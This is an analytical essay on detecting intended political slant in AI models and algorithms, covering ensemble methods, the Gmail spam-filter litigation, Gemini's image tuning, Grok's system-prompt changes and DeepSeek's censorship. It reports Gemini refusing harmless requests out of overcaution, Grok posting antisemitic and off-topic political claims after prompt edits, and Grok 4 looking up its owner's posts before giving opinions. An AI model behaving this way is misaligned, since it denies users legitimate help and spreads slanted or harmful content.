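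1. Training for harmlessness teaches a model to avoid hate speech, discrimination and exclusion. These aims reflect concern for harm and fairness, which psychologists associate with liberals. Developers do not train for loyalty, authority or sanctity, to which conservatives give more weight.
2. Training for honesty teaches a model to follow the best evidence and expert opinion. The denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict the right more often.
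3. A harmless and honest model must therefore lean left.
4. Researchers who call this lean a bias in need of correction are in effect arguing against alignment.

The seven consistent models that Labat and colleagues studied agreed almost completely, in all eight languages, that employers should not favour men over women and that same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples. They also agreed on using taxes to prevent pollution. Their answers differed between models and languages on work and family duties, such as whether people have a duty to have children. Labat and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may explain the pattern, since its guidelines often cover discrimination and environmental damage.

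The same pattern counts against a general lean to the left, because the models agreed only where the guidelines were fairly specific. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained for truthfulness also leaned left overall but preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. Training for harmlessness and honesty may well push models to the left on some issues without determining their positions on the rest.

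The argument also depends on who defines harm, and the definition is politically disputed. A conservative might see harm in high crime or weakened families and write different harm guidelines. Hagendorff acknowledges that alignment could include values such as community and authority but notes that developers do not currently consider them. The lean therefore results from developers' current choices, which they could change. The argument also barely addresses helpfulness, although a helpful assistant would write a persuasive essay for either side.

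Some aligned models do not show the predicted lean. The Llama model that Tam tested gave balanced answers to political openings. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which puts models through role-played political scenarios, seven of eight models leaned left and the eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre. Grok's average was not significantly different from zero, so it is better evidence that a model can avoid a clear left lean than that Grok leans right. Calling Grok misaligned because it does not lean left would make the prediction true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

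Hagendorff also maintains that political bias enters during post-training and is not simply absorbed from the internet. Ceron and colleagues found a similar but weaker lean in a base model, which is hard to reconcile with this claim. If part of the lean comes from the training text, the aims of alignment cannot make that part inevitable.

The fourth step does not follow from the third. Someone could accept that alignment tends to move models left and still want to reduce the effect on questions of value, without changing accurate answers about vaccines. The retraining experiment by Phan and colleagues suggests that developers can make a model more even-handed.

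A weaker version of the argument is enough for an inquiry into intent. If common safety aims predictably tilt models on discrimination and the environment, a lean on those issues is poor evidence that the developer wanted it, since the developer may have pursued harmlessness in spite of the political effect. A lean on taxes or trade would be harder to explain this way. Nor does this explanation excuse a developer who defined harm broadly because the definition would favour one side.

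## What slant would arise if nobody chose it?

Training for harmlessness and accuracy may tilt a model to the left even if its developer has no political aim. The size of a slant is therefore evidence of purpose only if it exceeds what ordinary choices would have produced. Researchers who study electoral maps handle a similar problem by having a computer draw thousands of maps with no partisan aim and checking where the real map falls among them.

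### Why neutral maps can favour one party

State legislatures draw most congressional districts in the United States, and the party in control can gerrymander them by arranging the boundaries to win more seats. Critics often infer gerrymandering when a party wins half the votes but far fewer than half the seats. Chen and Rodden (2013), in *Unintentional Gerrymandering*, showed that where people live can also produce such a result.

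Democrats tend to cluster in large cities and smaller industrial centres, where their candidates win by many more votes than they need. If a state had five districts of 100 voters each, with 90 Democrats in the city district and 40 in each of the other four, Democrats would make up half of the voters but win one seat out of five. To measure this effect in real states, Chen and Rodden had a program draw districts, then used local results from the 2000 presidential election to work out who would have won each one. In many states, Democrats with 50% of the votes could expect less than 50% of the seats.

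A set of simulated maps is called an ensemble. Researchers build and use one in four steps.

1. They divide the state into small areas with known populations and past votes, and write down the rules that every map must follow, such as equal populations and connected, reasonably compact districts.
2. A program draws a map that follows the rules, then changes it at random. One common method merges two neighbouring districts and splits the combined area into two new ones of equal population.
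3. The program repeats this thousands of times, and the researchers calculate the disputed feature of each map, such as the number of Republican seats.
4. They locate the real map in the resulting range. If only three of 10,000 simulated maps favour a party as strongly, the ordinary rules are an unlikely explanation for the real one.

### How the Supreme Court treats simulations

In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected an ensemble because it left out one of the legislature's aims. Republican legislators had openly tried to make District 1 safer for their party. Federal courts do not hear complaints about partisan gerrymandering, but the Constitution restricts sorting voters by race, which the challengers said the legislature had done. At least 90% of Black voters in the state had voted Democratic in 2020, so a map drawn by party could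 look very much like one drawn by race.

Kosuke Imai, an expert for the challengers, generated 20,000 maps using neither racial nor partisan data. On average, the simulated District 1 had a larger share of Black voters than the real one. The Court gave this result no weight because nothing in the simulations required District 1 to be a Republican seat. The state's expert calculated that District 1 would have voted Democratic in 2020 in 91% of the simulated maps. The simulations also did not account for the legislature's habit of starting from the existing map. The real plan kept 83% of the old district's core, compared with 69% in the average simulation.

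The lower court had also noticed that the Black share of District 1 stayed near 17% through many changes to the map, and concluded that the legislature was aiming for that number. The Supreme Court thought it was probably a side effect. The lower court had itself found that the district would tilt Republican at 17%, be a toss-up at 20% and tilt Democratic at 21% to 24%, so anyone who wanted a Republican seat would have ended up near 17%.

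The Court presumes that legislators act in good faith, so if evidence plausibly supports both a lawful and an unlawful motive, judges must infer the lawful one. Challengers without direct evidence will therefore usually need an alternative map that achieves the legislature's partisan aim with more racial balance. The Court reasoned that any expert with a computer could easily draw such a map if one were possible, so failing to offer one suggests that none exists.

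Later rulings have made this harder for challengers. In *Abbott v. League of United Latin American Citizens* (2025), an expert had generated tens of thousands of Texas maps that favoured Republicans, which answered the main objection to Imai's work. According to Justice Kagan's dissent, none had racial demographics anything like those of the real map. The Supreme Court still let Texas use its map, partly because the challengers had not produced one viable alternative that met the state's partisan goals. In April 2026 the Court reversed the lower court's decision, with three justices dissenting.

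Two days later, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) applied similar requirements to claims under the Voting Rights Act. An alternative map must achieve all of the state's lawful goals just as well as the real map does, and challengers may not use race to draw it. The Supreme Court repeated the "just as well" standard in *Allen v. Milligan* that June. In October it sent two cases about Washington State's map back to a lower court to reconsider in light of *Callais* (Hutzler, 2026, *With Voting Rights Act gutted, Supreme Court vacates discrimination finding*).

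*Callais* nevertheless supports the basic idea of an ensemble. The majority opinion describes a state's lawful criteria as settings in a map-drawing algorithm and measures a minority voter's opportunity against the maps those settings would produce. If many of those maps had districts where minority voters were the majority, and the state rejected all of them without a legitimate reason, the Court would see a strong inference of racial motive.

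### Building an ensemble of models

For a language model, political advantage is the suspected motive, and aims such as safety and accuracy are permitted. An investigator with the developer's cooperation could train many variants of a model, changing only choices that developers ordinarily make without regard to politics.

1. List the choices behind the released model and the realistic alternatives to each. These might include other examples for the quality filter, other mixtures of training text, other suppliers of raters, and other random seeds (numbers that determine a model's starting values and the order in which it processes its training text).
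2. Pick combinations of these choices at random and train a variant on each.
3. Discard the variants that fail the developer's own requirements for ability and safety, much as a map-drawing program discards districts with unequal populations.
4. Send all the remaining variants the same paired requests and calculate each one's refusal gap.
5. Locate the released model's gap among them.

The safety requirement in step 3 avoids the mistake the Court found in Imai's simulations. Variants trained without effort to prevent abuse would refuse little from either side, so their gaps would be close to zero. The released model would then differ from them because of its safety training, and an investigator could mistake that difference for the result of a political choice.

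Suppose the auditor confirms the six-point gap from the audit of 400 pairs with 10,000 new pairs, and that the developer trains 200 acceptable variants. Their gaps average 4 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The released model's distance from the average is

(6 − 4) / 1.5 ≈ 1.3 standard deviations.

If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 9% of the variants, or 18 of the 200, have a gap at least as large as the released model's. The released model's gap is therefore clearly different from zero, but not clearly different from the gaps that arise when nobody chooses a slant.

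| Gap in the released model | Distance from the variants' average | Variants at least as far out in that direction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 2.7 standard deviations above | About 1 in 260 | Something outside the ordinary choices probably contributed |
| 6 points | 1.3 above | About 1 in 11 | Ordinary choices could explain it |
| 4 points | 0 | About 1 in 2 | Ordinary choices could explain it |
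| 0 points | 2.7 below | About 1 in 260 | Somebody probably corrected the slant |

A model that treats both sides identically is as unusual in this ensemble as one with an eight-point gap. The average gap of four points only estimates what ordinary choices produce. It isn't necessarily fair, because those choices may include skewed labels that nobody would defend. An eight-point gap doesn't prove a political purpose, because the developer may have made an odd choice for another reason that the investigator forgot to include.

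The auditor needs so many pairs because an audit of 400 pairs has a standard error of up to about 2 points, which is larger than the spread among the variants. The number of variants also limits how strong the evidence can be. A model built by ordinary choices has a 1 in 20 chance of being more slanted than all 19 variants it is compared with, so an investigator needs at least 19 variants to reach the usual 5% threshold and 99 to reach 1%.

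A map or a model can be chosen for its slant even if that slant is within the range that arises without political intent. A Washington Monthly article describes, with some scepticism, the contrary argument about maps, that a map's bias cannot be due to gerrymandering if the map does not differ substantially from the simulated ones. But a developer who wanted a slanted model could train 20 variants, measure their politics and release the most slanted one. In the running example, its gap would be about 6.8 points on average, which is less than two standard deviations above the mean. The size of the gap would not reveal the selection, though the developer's records might.

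### Who decides which choices are ordinary?

In a separate opinion in *Alexander*, Justice Thomas objects that courts have no principled way to decide what a neutral map would look like. He argues that the traditional criteria for drawing districts amount to any relevant consideration other than race. They often conflict, and ranking them requires political judgement.

This is a serious problem for models too. Suppose the developer usually hires raters in university towns, and the variants use only such raters. Their average gap is 4 points, and the released model looks ordinary. Adding raters from the rest of the country might lower the average to 2 points. With the same spread, the released model would then be 2.7 standard deviations above it. An investigator should report both results, as with a disputed control in a regression, because the narrower ensemble shows whether this release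 was unusual for this developer and the wider one shows whether the developer's usual practice is itself a source of slant. An ensemble cannot reveal the effect of any choice that stays the same in every variant, because that choice becomes part of the baseline.

In *Alexander*, the Court largely accepted the legislature's account of its own aims. Accepting a developer's account as readily would be risky, for the same reason that researchers should choose their statistical controls in advance. It would be safer to consider only aims and alternatives documented before the dispute.

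The Court gave three reasons for presuming good faith: legislators swear an oath to follow the Constitution, an accusation of racial sorting is grave, and losing parties may try to use the courts as political weapons. A company swears no oath, and most people would consider political slant in a chatbot less shameful than sorting citizens by race. The third reason does apply, since politicians and rival companies have reasons to accuse a developer of bias. This supports caution about weak evidence, but not a rule that every ambiguity must favour the developer.

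Outside critics also can't produce the equivalent of an alternative map, because they can't retrain a commercial model. They usually lack both the developer's training recipe and the computing power. In her dissent in the Texas case, Justice Kagan noted that the challengers had declined discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) to save time, and that this probably explained why they had no map based on the state's own criteria. For language models, it would be fairer to ask the developer for the alternative, since only the developer can produce it easily.

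### Making an ensemble affordable

Training 200 full-size versions of a commercial model would be absurdly expensive. A cheaper design keeps the base model fixed and varies only post-training. This can show whether the raters, examples and thresholds were unusual, but any slant from pretraining will affect every variant and so go unnoticed. (Comparing base and finished models can help to detect it.)

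Investigators could also train small models. In *The MultiBERTs* (2022), Google researchers released 25 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. Olmo 3's developers trained many tiny models to choose its mixture of training text. Developers who work this way already have a partial ensemble and would only need to test it for political differences. Tiny models cannot write persuasive essays, so the test would have to measure something simpler, such as how well each model predicts speeches by different parties.

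Results from small models may not apply to large ones. Fulay and colleagues found that larger reward models usually leaned further left, so a full-size assistant compared with small variants could look deliberately slanted just because it is larger. To avoid this, the developer can train a small model with the released model's recipe and compare it with the small variants. This shows whether the recipe is unusual at that scale, though a choice that has little effect on a small model might still matter in a large one.

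### Equally good models with less slant

An ensemble can also show whether the developer passed over a less slanted model of the same quality. Such models often exist because many different models can perform a task equally well overall (model multiplicity). For example, two toxicity filters might each classify 95% of posts correctly, but one might wrongly block mostly conservative posts while the other's errors fall evenly on both sides. The developer then cannot use accuracy to justify choosing the more slanted filter.

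In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) point out that if several models are equally accurate, a developer can consider other qualities, such as fairness, without giving up accuracy. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues draw on this point to argue that companies using algorithms in areas such as hiring, lending and housing should have a legal duty to look for a less discriminatory version before deployment. Their proposal builds on the established rule that an employer can lose a disparate-impact case by refusing an equally effective alternative.

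Suppose that 60 of the 200 variants match the released model on every test the developer uses, and one of these has a refusal gap of only 1 point. The investigator should first test it on new pairs of requests, because a variant picked for its small gap may owe part of that result to chance. If the gap stays small, the importance of the developer's decision not to use this variant depends mainly on what the developer knew and when.

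If the developer knew before release that the variant was just as good, rejecting it without a credible reason would be evidence of purpose, as with the relabelled toxicity filter. A developer who never looked for an alternative may have been careless but has shown no preference for the slanted model. A refusal after release is weaker evidence, because replacing a model means repeating safety tests and may disrupt products that depend on it. But this reason no longer applies at the next release, when the developer has to retrain and retest anyway.

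The developer might also object that the alternative is not as good. *Callais* requires an alternative map to meet every lawful objective as well as the original does. Applied literally, almost no alternative language model could meet this standard, because an assistant has hundreds of abilities and any variant will be slightly worse at some of them. A more sensible rule would ignore differences no larger than those caused by a new random seed. If reseeding typically changes a coding score by one point, a variant that scores half a point lower is not meaningfully worse.

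### Comparing rival developers

Critics who can't train variants can compare rival assistants as a rough substitute. If most assistants share a lean, it probably has shared causes, such as similar web text and safety aims. A lean found only in one company's assistant suggests a deliberate choice if it also matches the opinions of the company's owner.

However, rival models are not a proper ensemble, because they are few and not independent. Among six similar assistants, each has a one-in-six chance of being the most slanted even if nobody intended a slant. Developers may also hire raters from the same suppliers or train on text that a competitor's model generated. A shared lean doesn't rule out intent either, because if the staff of several companies had similar politics and acted on them, their models would lean the same way.

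In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked models from different parts of the world to describe many politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations. They then analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. The judgements differed between models from different regions. American models also differed significantly from one another on progressive values, in line with popular beliefs about the companies' politics. They conclude that a model's ideology appears to reflect its creators' worldview.

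The regional differences are weak evidence of what the creators wanted, because developers in different regions also tend to differ in their training text, raters, customers and laws. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A developer that trains a model to comply intends the resulting slant, even if only to avoid punishment. But government-coordinated news in the training text can have a similar effect without the developer choosing it, and comparing countries cannot distinguish these two causes. The American comparison is more informative because the companies operate under the same national laws, although their training methods still differ.

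Two of the other findings suggest that creators are only part of the explanation. The same model made different judgements in different languages. Chinese models aimed at an international market also differed from those aimed at a domestic one. This may be because developers adapt models to their intended users, or because the two groups of models learned from different text.

### Owners and audiences

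Economists have examined the same question for newspapers. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro identified phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other, such as the Republicans' "death tax" and the Democrats' "estate tax" for the same tax. They measured how often American daily newspapers used each side's phrases and compared the result with local readers' politics and the paper's ownership. Readers' politics accounted for roughly 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less.

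They could separate the two influences because a newspaper chain often owns papers in both conservative and liberal areas. If owners imposed their own politics, papers in the same chain should resemble each other wherever they were sold, but their slant mostly followed the local market. A newspaper's slant can therefore match its owner's politics because both are in a place with similar politics. An assistant's slant might similarly match its owner's views because the assistant attracts users who share them.

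A slant adopted for profit can still be intended. If a developer deliberately makes its assistant more conservative to attract conservative customers, the slant is intended even if the owner is a liberal. But if the developer trains on all its users' ratings to make answers more popular, and those users are mostly conservative, the resulting slant is a by-product. Gentzkow and Shapiro's result concerns which influence best predicts slant, and either kind of decision could produce the same statistical pattern.

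Separating the owner's influence from the audience's is harder for assistants than for newspapers. Most AI companies sell one main family of models to everybody, so two companies usually differ in owner, users and training recipe all at once. An investigator should look for cases in which only some of these change. For example, if a company bought an existing assistant and kept the same underlying model, the investigator could compare the assistant's answers before and after the sale.

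Two companies may also build assistants on the same finished model. Suppose one assistant refuses conservative requests 6 points more often than liberal ones, and the other refuses liberal requests 3 points more often than conservative ones. The shared model cannot explain this 9-point difference, so the investigator should ask each company what system prompt, filters and extra training it added.

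## What have real disputes about political slant shown?

Few disputes about political slant in an algorithm have reached a court. The one that went furthest concerns a spam filter, not a language model. Like the refusals in the running example, it raised the question of whether a large difference in how a program treats two parties shows that the company behind it wanted that difference.

### Gmail and the 2020 election

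Before the 2020 US election, computer scientists at North Carolina State University opened 102 email accounts, 34 each with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They signed the accounts up to the mailing lists of both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates, and collected 318,108 emails in five months. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) reports that in accounts nobody touched after signing up, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam. The other two services marked Democratic emails as spam more often than Republican ones. Outlook's rates were 95.8% and 75.4%, and Yahoo's differed by 14.2 percentage points.

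Gmail delivered about 32% of Republican emails to the inbox, compared with 92% of Democratic ones. The Republican rate was 35% of the Democratic rate, far below the 80% threshold in employment law's four-fifths rule.

Because the two parties sent different emails, the researchers matched Republican emails with similar Democratic ones, first on ten features, such as length, readability, capital letters and number of links, and then separately on subject matter. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison.

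One factor missing from the matching was how the campaigns sent their emails. Iqbal and colleagues did not match on the sender's server, because both parties relied mainly on a few large marketing firms that a filter was unlikely to block outright. But a filter can also react to how a sender uses such a firm. Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025) cites experts who track spam worldwide and say that WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, uses much spammier methods to send email than its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. Their observation is about 2025, so it only suggests what may have happened in 2020.

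The other missing factor was how millions of recipients had reacted to the same emails. Google says its filter learns from what users mark as spam. If recipients marked Republican emails as spam more often, whether because there were too many or because they disliked the party, the filter would have learned to block them. The slant would then be a by-product of a rule Google adopted to please its users.

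A further experiment partly supports this explanation. In four Gmail accounts, the researchers moved every email from the spam folder to the inbox every five days. The share of Republican emails marked as spam fell to 5.34%, and the Democratic share fell to zero. The same treatment hardly changed the filtering in Outlook and Yahoo. Gmail evidently adapts quickly to what an account's owner does, but the experiment could not show that other people's complaints had caused the gap in the untouched accounts.

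### Why the Federal Election Commission dropped the complaint

In April 2022, the Republican National Committee (RNC) and two other party committees cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law. They argued that Google had made an illegal corporate contribution to Joe Biden's campaign and other Democrats by keeping Republican emails out of inboxes. A benefit counts as a contribution only if it is given to influence an election, so the complaint depended on Google's intent.

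Google replied that it applied the same filter to all bulk senders, for commercial reasons. The FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* notes that Google did not explain specifically why the filter had treated the parties so differently. The FEC's lawyers still recommended dropping the complaint. They reasoned that even if the study proved a disparate impact, a commercial service does not become a contribution because one candidate benefits. They also noted that the researchers had seen no reason to believe that the email services had created the biases deliberately. The commissioners agreed by six votes to none in January 2023 (Allen, 2023, *Certification*). By law, no more than three commissioners can belong to the same party, so the decision had bipartisan support.

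A weakness in the lawyers' argument is that a good commercial reason for having a spam filter does not explain why the filter blocks one party more than the other. Likewise, the developer in the running example could prove that its toxicity filter exists to reduce abuse without explaining the gap between 12% and 4%. The FEC had to decide only whether the evidence justified an investigation. Because it decided against one, it never examined Google's internal records.

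In August 2022 the FEC had approved Google's proposal for a pilot programme in which emails from registered campaigns that met certain security criteria would initially bypass the usual filter. A company that wanted to suppress Republican emails would have had little reason to propose this, though by the time of the approval Google had a strong reason to look fair because of the complaint.

### RNC v. Google

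The RNC sued in October 2022, alleging that since December 2021 Gmail had sent to spam nearly all the emails the RNC sent in the last days of each month, when its appeals raise the most money.

Google had offered several explanations during the year: user complaints, too many emails, a possible fault in how the RNC authenticated its address, and a filter that accumulated spam reports over the month. The RNC's contractors replied that authentication was working and that complaints had not risen. The failed explanations could suggest pretext, or just that engineers were guessing how a filter that learns from its users behaves.

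The RNC also ran a small paired test. It sent two groups of users the same email from the same sender, changing only the link to its donation page. One version reached inboxes at a normal rate, while Gmail sent almost all copies of the other to spam.

Section 230, a federal law, protects online services that filter objectionable material in good faith, so the RNC had to allege facts from which a court could infer bad faith. In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2023), Judge Daniel Calabretta of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California called the case relatively close but dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it. He found the university study "insufficient, standing alone", for three reasons.

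1. The researchers attributed no motive to Google.
2. All three email services had a political lean, even if Gmail's was the largest.
3. Gmail's filter reacted fastest to users, which made their input a more plausible cause than bad faith.

The judge added that Google had worked with the RNC for almost a year, and that its advice had improved the delivery of the party's emails apart from the monthly drop. The RNC's own test also weakened its case, because neither version of the email should have reached the inbox if Google had been blocking the RNC for its politics. The RNC's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the test did not support a finding that Gmail blocked emails because of their sender or political content.

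The paired test is much better evidence than the comparison with other services. It rules out a simple instruction to block the RNC, but not a slant that works through technical features more common in one party's emails. The comparison shows that a filter can lean without anybody intending it, but Gmail's gap was almost three times as wide as Outlook's, and three services are too few to show what is normal.

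The RNC returned to court and added that the monthly diversions had stopped when it filed the lawsuit, although it sent even more email before the November election. *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection*, a commentary on the case by the law professor Goldman, quotes the judge's second ruling, from July 2024. The judge wrote that there might be a technical reason for the sudden change, but that the timing and the lack of a clear explanation made an absence of good faith "sufficiently plausible" at that early stage. A gap of 59 points between the parties had not been enough to make bad faith plausible, but the suspicious timing of the change, together with the earlier allegations, was enough.

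But a plausible allegation is far from proved, and the RNC lost anyway because it could not identify a law that Google had broken. Courthouse News' *GOP suit against Google tossed* describes the main grounds. California's civil rights statute for businesses, the Unruh Act, does not cover political affiliation, which the legislature had declined to add when it amended the act. Under the state's unfair competition law, the judge had to consider harm to Gmail's users, who could open their spam folders at any time.

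On January 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts. The decision rests mostly on the relationship between the parties. The RNC was not a Gmail user and had not tried to become one, so it could not sue under the Unruh Act or rely on the duties that a carrier owes its customers. It also could not obtain an order against future filtering because, by its own account, the problem had ended in October 2022. The judges did not decide why Gmail had filtered the emails. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, expected the RNC to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

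Goldman also writes that the evidence of partisan bias in the filter has never been credible. That is fair about motive but too dismissive of the measurements, which show a real difference in results during the study. The allegation continued after the lawsuit ended, and in August 2025 Ferguson (2025), then chairman of the FTC, warned Google's parent company in a letter that partisan filtering might violate the FTC Act. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the letter did not announce a new investigation, and Google denied any political bias.

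Gmail's gap was most likely a by-product of user complaints and sending habits, but nobody has confirmed this. The lawsuit ended before discovery, so the RNC never obtained the records that could have settled the question. The most useful records would have shown which signals led Gmail to send RNC emails to spam at the end of each month, and whether anyone at Google changed the filter in October 2022.

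### Gemini's images

In February 2024 Google launched a feature that let its Gemini assistant create pictures of people. Users found that it changed the race of historical figures, for example by showing Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and that it often declined to depict white people. Google suspended the feature about three weeks after launch.

Unlike in the Gmail case, the company publicly explained what it had done. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the Google executive responsible, writes that the team deliberately tuned the feature to show a range of people. The reason given is that its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. Raghavan names two mistakes. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as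 those about a particular historical setting. The model also became more cautious than Google wanted and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

Google had a reason to worry about race in image software before anyone accused it of political bias. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* reports that Google's photo app had once sorted a picture of two Black people into a category labelled "gorillas", and that other companies' face-recognition systems had worked badly for people who were not white. This history supports Google's account of the tuning, though it also shows that the attention to race was deliberate.

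Whether Google intended the slant depends on which effect one means. Google chose to diversify the people in its pictures because it wanted that effect. If that choice counts as political, as many conservatives believe, Google intended that much. The false history and the refusals seem unintended. Raghavan writes that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to depict any group or to create inaccurate images. This is believable because a company gains nothing from a picture that every user can see is wrong, and because Google withdrew the feature instead of defending the results. In the terms of *Feeney*, Google did not reaffirm those results once it knew about them.

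The explanation still comes from an interested party and was given after the scandal. Michigan Public (2024) reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote to staff that some responses had "shown bias", and that Google promised better launch procedures and more thorough testing. His admission doesn't establish that the bias was intended, since it could have been a by-product. The best evidence would be the results of tests from before the launch. They would show carelessness if nobody had asked for historical pictures, and intent if testers had reported the false pictures and a manager had approved them as good for representation.

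The episode is a poor guide to how Gemini handles politics in text. Google built the image feature on a separate model, Imagen 2. Gemini also gave one-sided political answers far less often than its competitors in *The Washington Post*'s June 2026 test.

### Grok's changing instructions

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. It is the best case for studying instructions because xAI changed its instructions several times in 2025 and published many of them.

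On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated topics such as baseball. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, review every change to them, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In February, an xAI executive had similarly blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

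Somebody almost certainly intended these slants, since both came from written instructions about a political subject. It is less clear whose purpose they served. If xAI's account is right, an employee acted against company policy, and the case resembles planted slant, except that the person responsible worked inside the company. That account would be easier to accept if xAI had named the employee or published the internal record of the change. A second unauthorised edit within three months suggests either weak controls or an incomplete explanation.

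The July changes were more openly political. Early that month xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt telling it to assume that subjective views in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness, and a few days later it blamed a separate update to code that ran before the model received a request. For 16 hours, that update had restored old instructions to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. By xAI's account, the extremist answers were a by-product of instructions meant to make Grok blunt and engaging.

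Other evidence points to purpose more directly. In July a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and Grok answered misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by the next morning. Grok's answer then changed to low birth rates, one of Musk's regular concerns. Because Musk objected to the answer's content and announced the change beforehand, this is better evidence of intent than most disputes offer, although it covers a single question.

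A model can also match its owner's views without being instructed to. After Grok 4 was released on July 9, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. The software developer Simon Willison checked the system prompt and found no instruction to do this. xAI explained that the model, when asked what it thought, reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked up what its company or Musk had said. The company then changed the prompt to stop the searches. If its explanation is right, the agreement was a by-product of the model's information about who made it.

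### Comparing answers before and after a change

When a developer publishes its prompts, investigators can measure the effect of a changed instruction by asking the assistant the same questions before and after the change. *The New York Times* did this in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), using 41 political questions and the successive prompts that xAI had published. By July 11, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The instructions therefore had an effect, but it varied by topic, and a test limited to social questions would have suggested an overall shift to the left.

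The method fails if several things change at once. Within about a week in July 2025, xAI edited Grok's prompt more than once, altered the code around it, and released a new model. X users were also trying to provoke extreme answers, and the bot was imitating those users. A comparison of Grok's public posts from the start and end of that week would combine all these effects.

One remedy is a comparison version that went through everything except the change under study. Suppose the assistant in the running example had a refusal gap of 2 percentage points in June and 8 in July, after the developer both rewrote the system prompt and released a new model. The developer also sells access to the bare model, without its system prompt, and there the gap rose from 2 points to 5. The estimated effect of the prompt is the rise in the first version minus the rise in the second:

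(8 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 3 points.

Economists call this difference-in-differences. It assumes that the new model would have shifted both versions equally if the prompt had stayed the same, which may be false if the new model follows instructions more closely.

The calculation is also less precise than it looks. If each of the four audits used 400 pairs of requests, each gap would have a standard error of about 2 points. The combined standard error would be √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points, so an effect of 3 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the combined error to 1 point would take 16 times as many pairs, or 6,400 in each audit.

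A better test is for an investigator to run the prompts from before and after the change on the same model on the same day, so that only the prompt differs. This requires the complete prompts and continued access to the model. A published prompt may not contain every instruction that reaches a model, as the code that xAI blamed in July shows.

The RNC's strongest argument also compared before and after, using the end of the diversions in October 2022, but it didn't compare the RNC with other senders. If the filter had also stopped diverting month-end emails from other bulk senders with similar habits that October, a general change to the filter would have been the obvious explanation. The timing would have looked much worse for Google if only the RNC's emails had recovered.

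Evidence of the reason for a change has to come from elsewhere, such as the wording of the instruction or a statement like Musk's.

### DeepSeek and the duty to refuse

Chinese models are unusual because the law provides evidence of purpose. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require "core socialist values" and forbid content such as incitement to subvert state power or material that undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, sets numerical requirements for these duties. A developer must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and in testing the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. The developer must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and in testing the model may refuse no more than 5% of those.

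A developer that meets the first target has sought those refusals, whatever it thinks of the policy. The second target shows that regulators do not want models to avoid politics altogether, so if a Chinese model refuses a harmless question about the constitution, the refusal is probably a by-product of training on the forbidden subjects, much as Gemini became more cautious than Google wanted.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, which allowed outsiders to find out where its refusals came from. For *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025), *WIRED* compared R1 in DeepSeek's own app, on another company's servers and on a private computer. In the app, R1 sometimes began a frank answer about a sensitive subject, but then the text disappeared and a refusal replaced it. This happened only in the app because it comes from a filter outside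 the model. But even on a private computer, the model refused some questions and answered others in the Chinese government's terms, so part of the slant was in the weights.

The filter and the model's training can both block the same question, so their separate effects do not simply add up to the app's total refusals. Suppose the app refuses 30 of 100 sensitive questions and the bare model refuses 18. The difference is 12, but the filter might also have blocked many of the other 18 if the model had tried to answer them. Measuring the filter alone would require running it on answers from a model without trained-in refusals.

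In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects that experts had identified as censored in China. R1 1776 answered questions that R1 had avoided. This suggests that R1 had learned much of the relevant information in pretraining and that later training had taught it not to use that information. The inference is uncertain because R1 1776 could also have learned some of the answers from Perplexity's training examples.

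Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter and less accurate answers. They did so in English too, although government media make up much less of the available English text. If the slant came entirely from censored Chinese text, we would expect switching to English to reduce it more.

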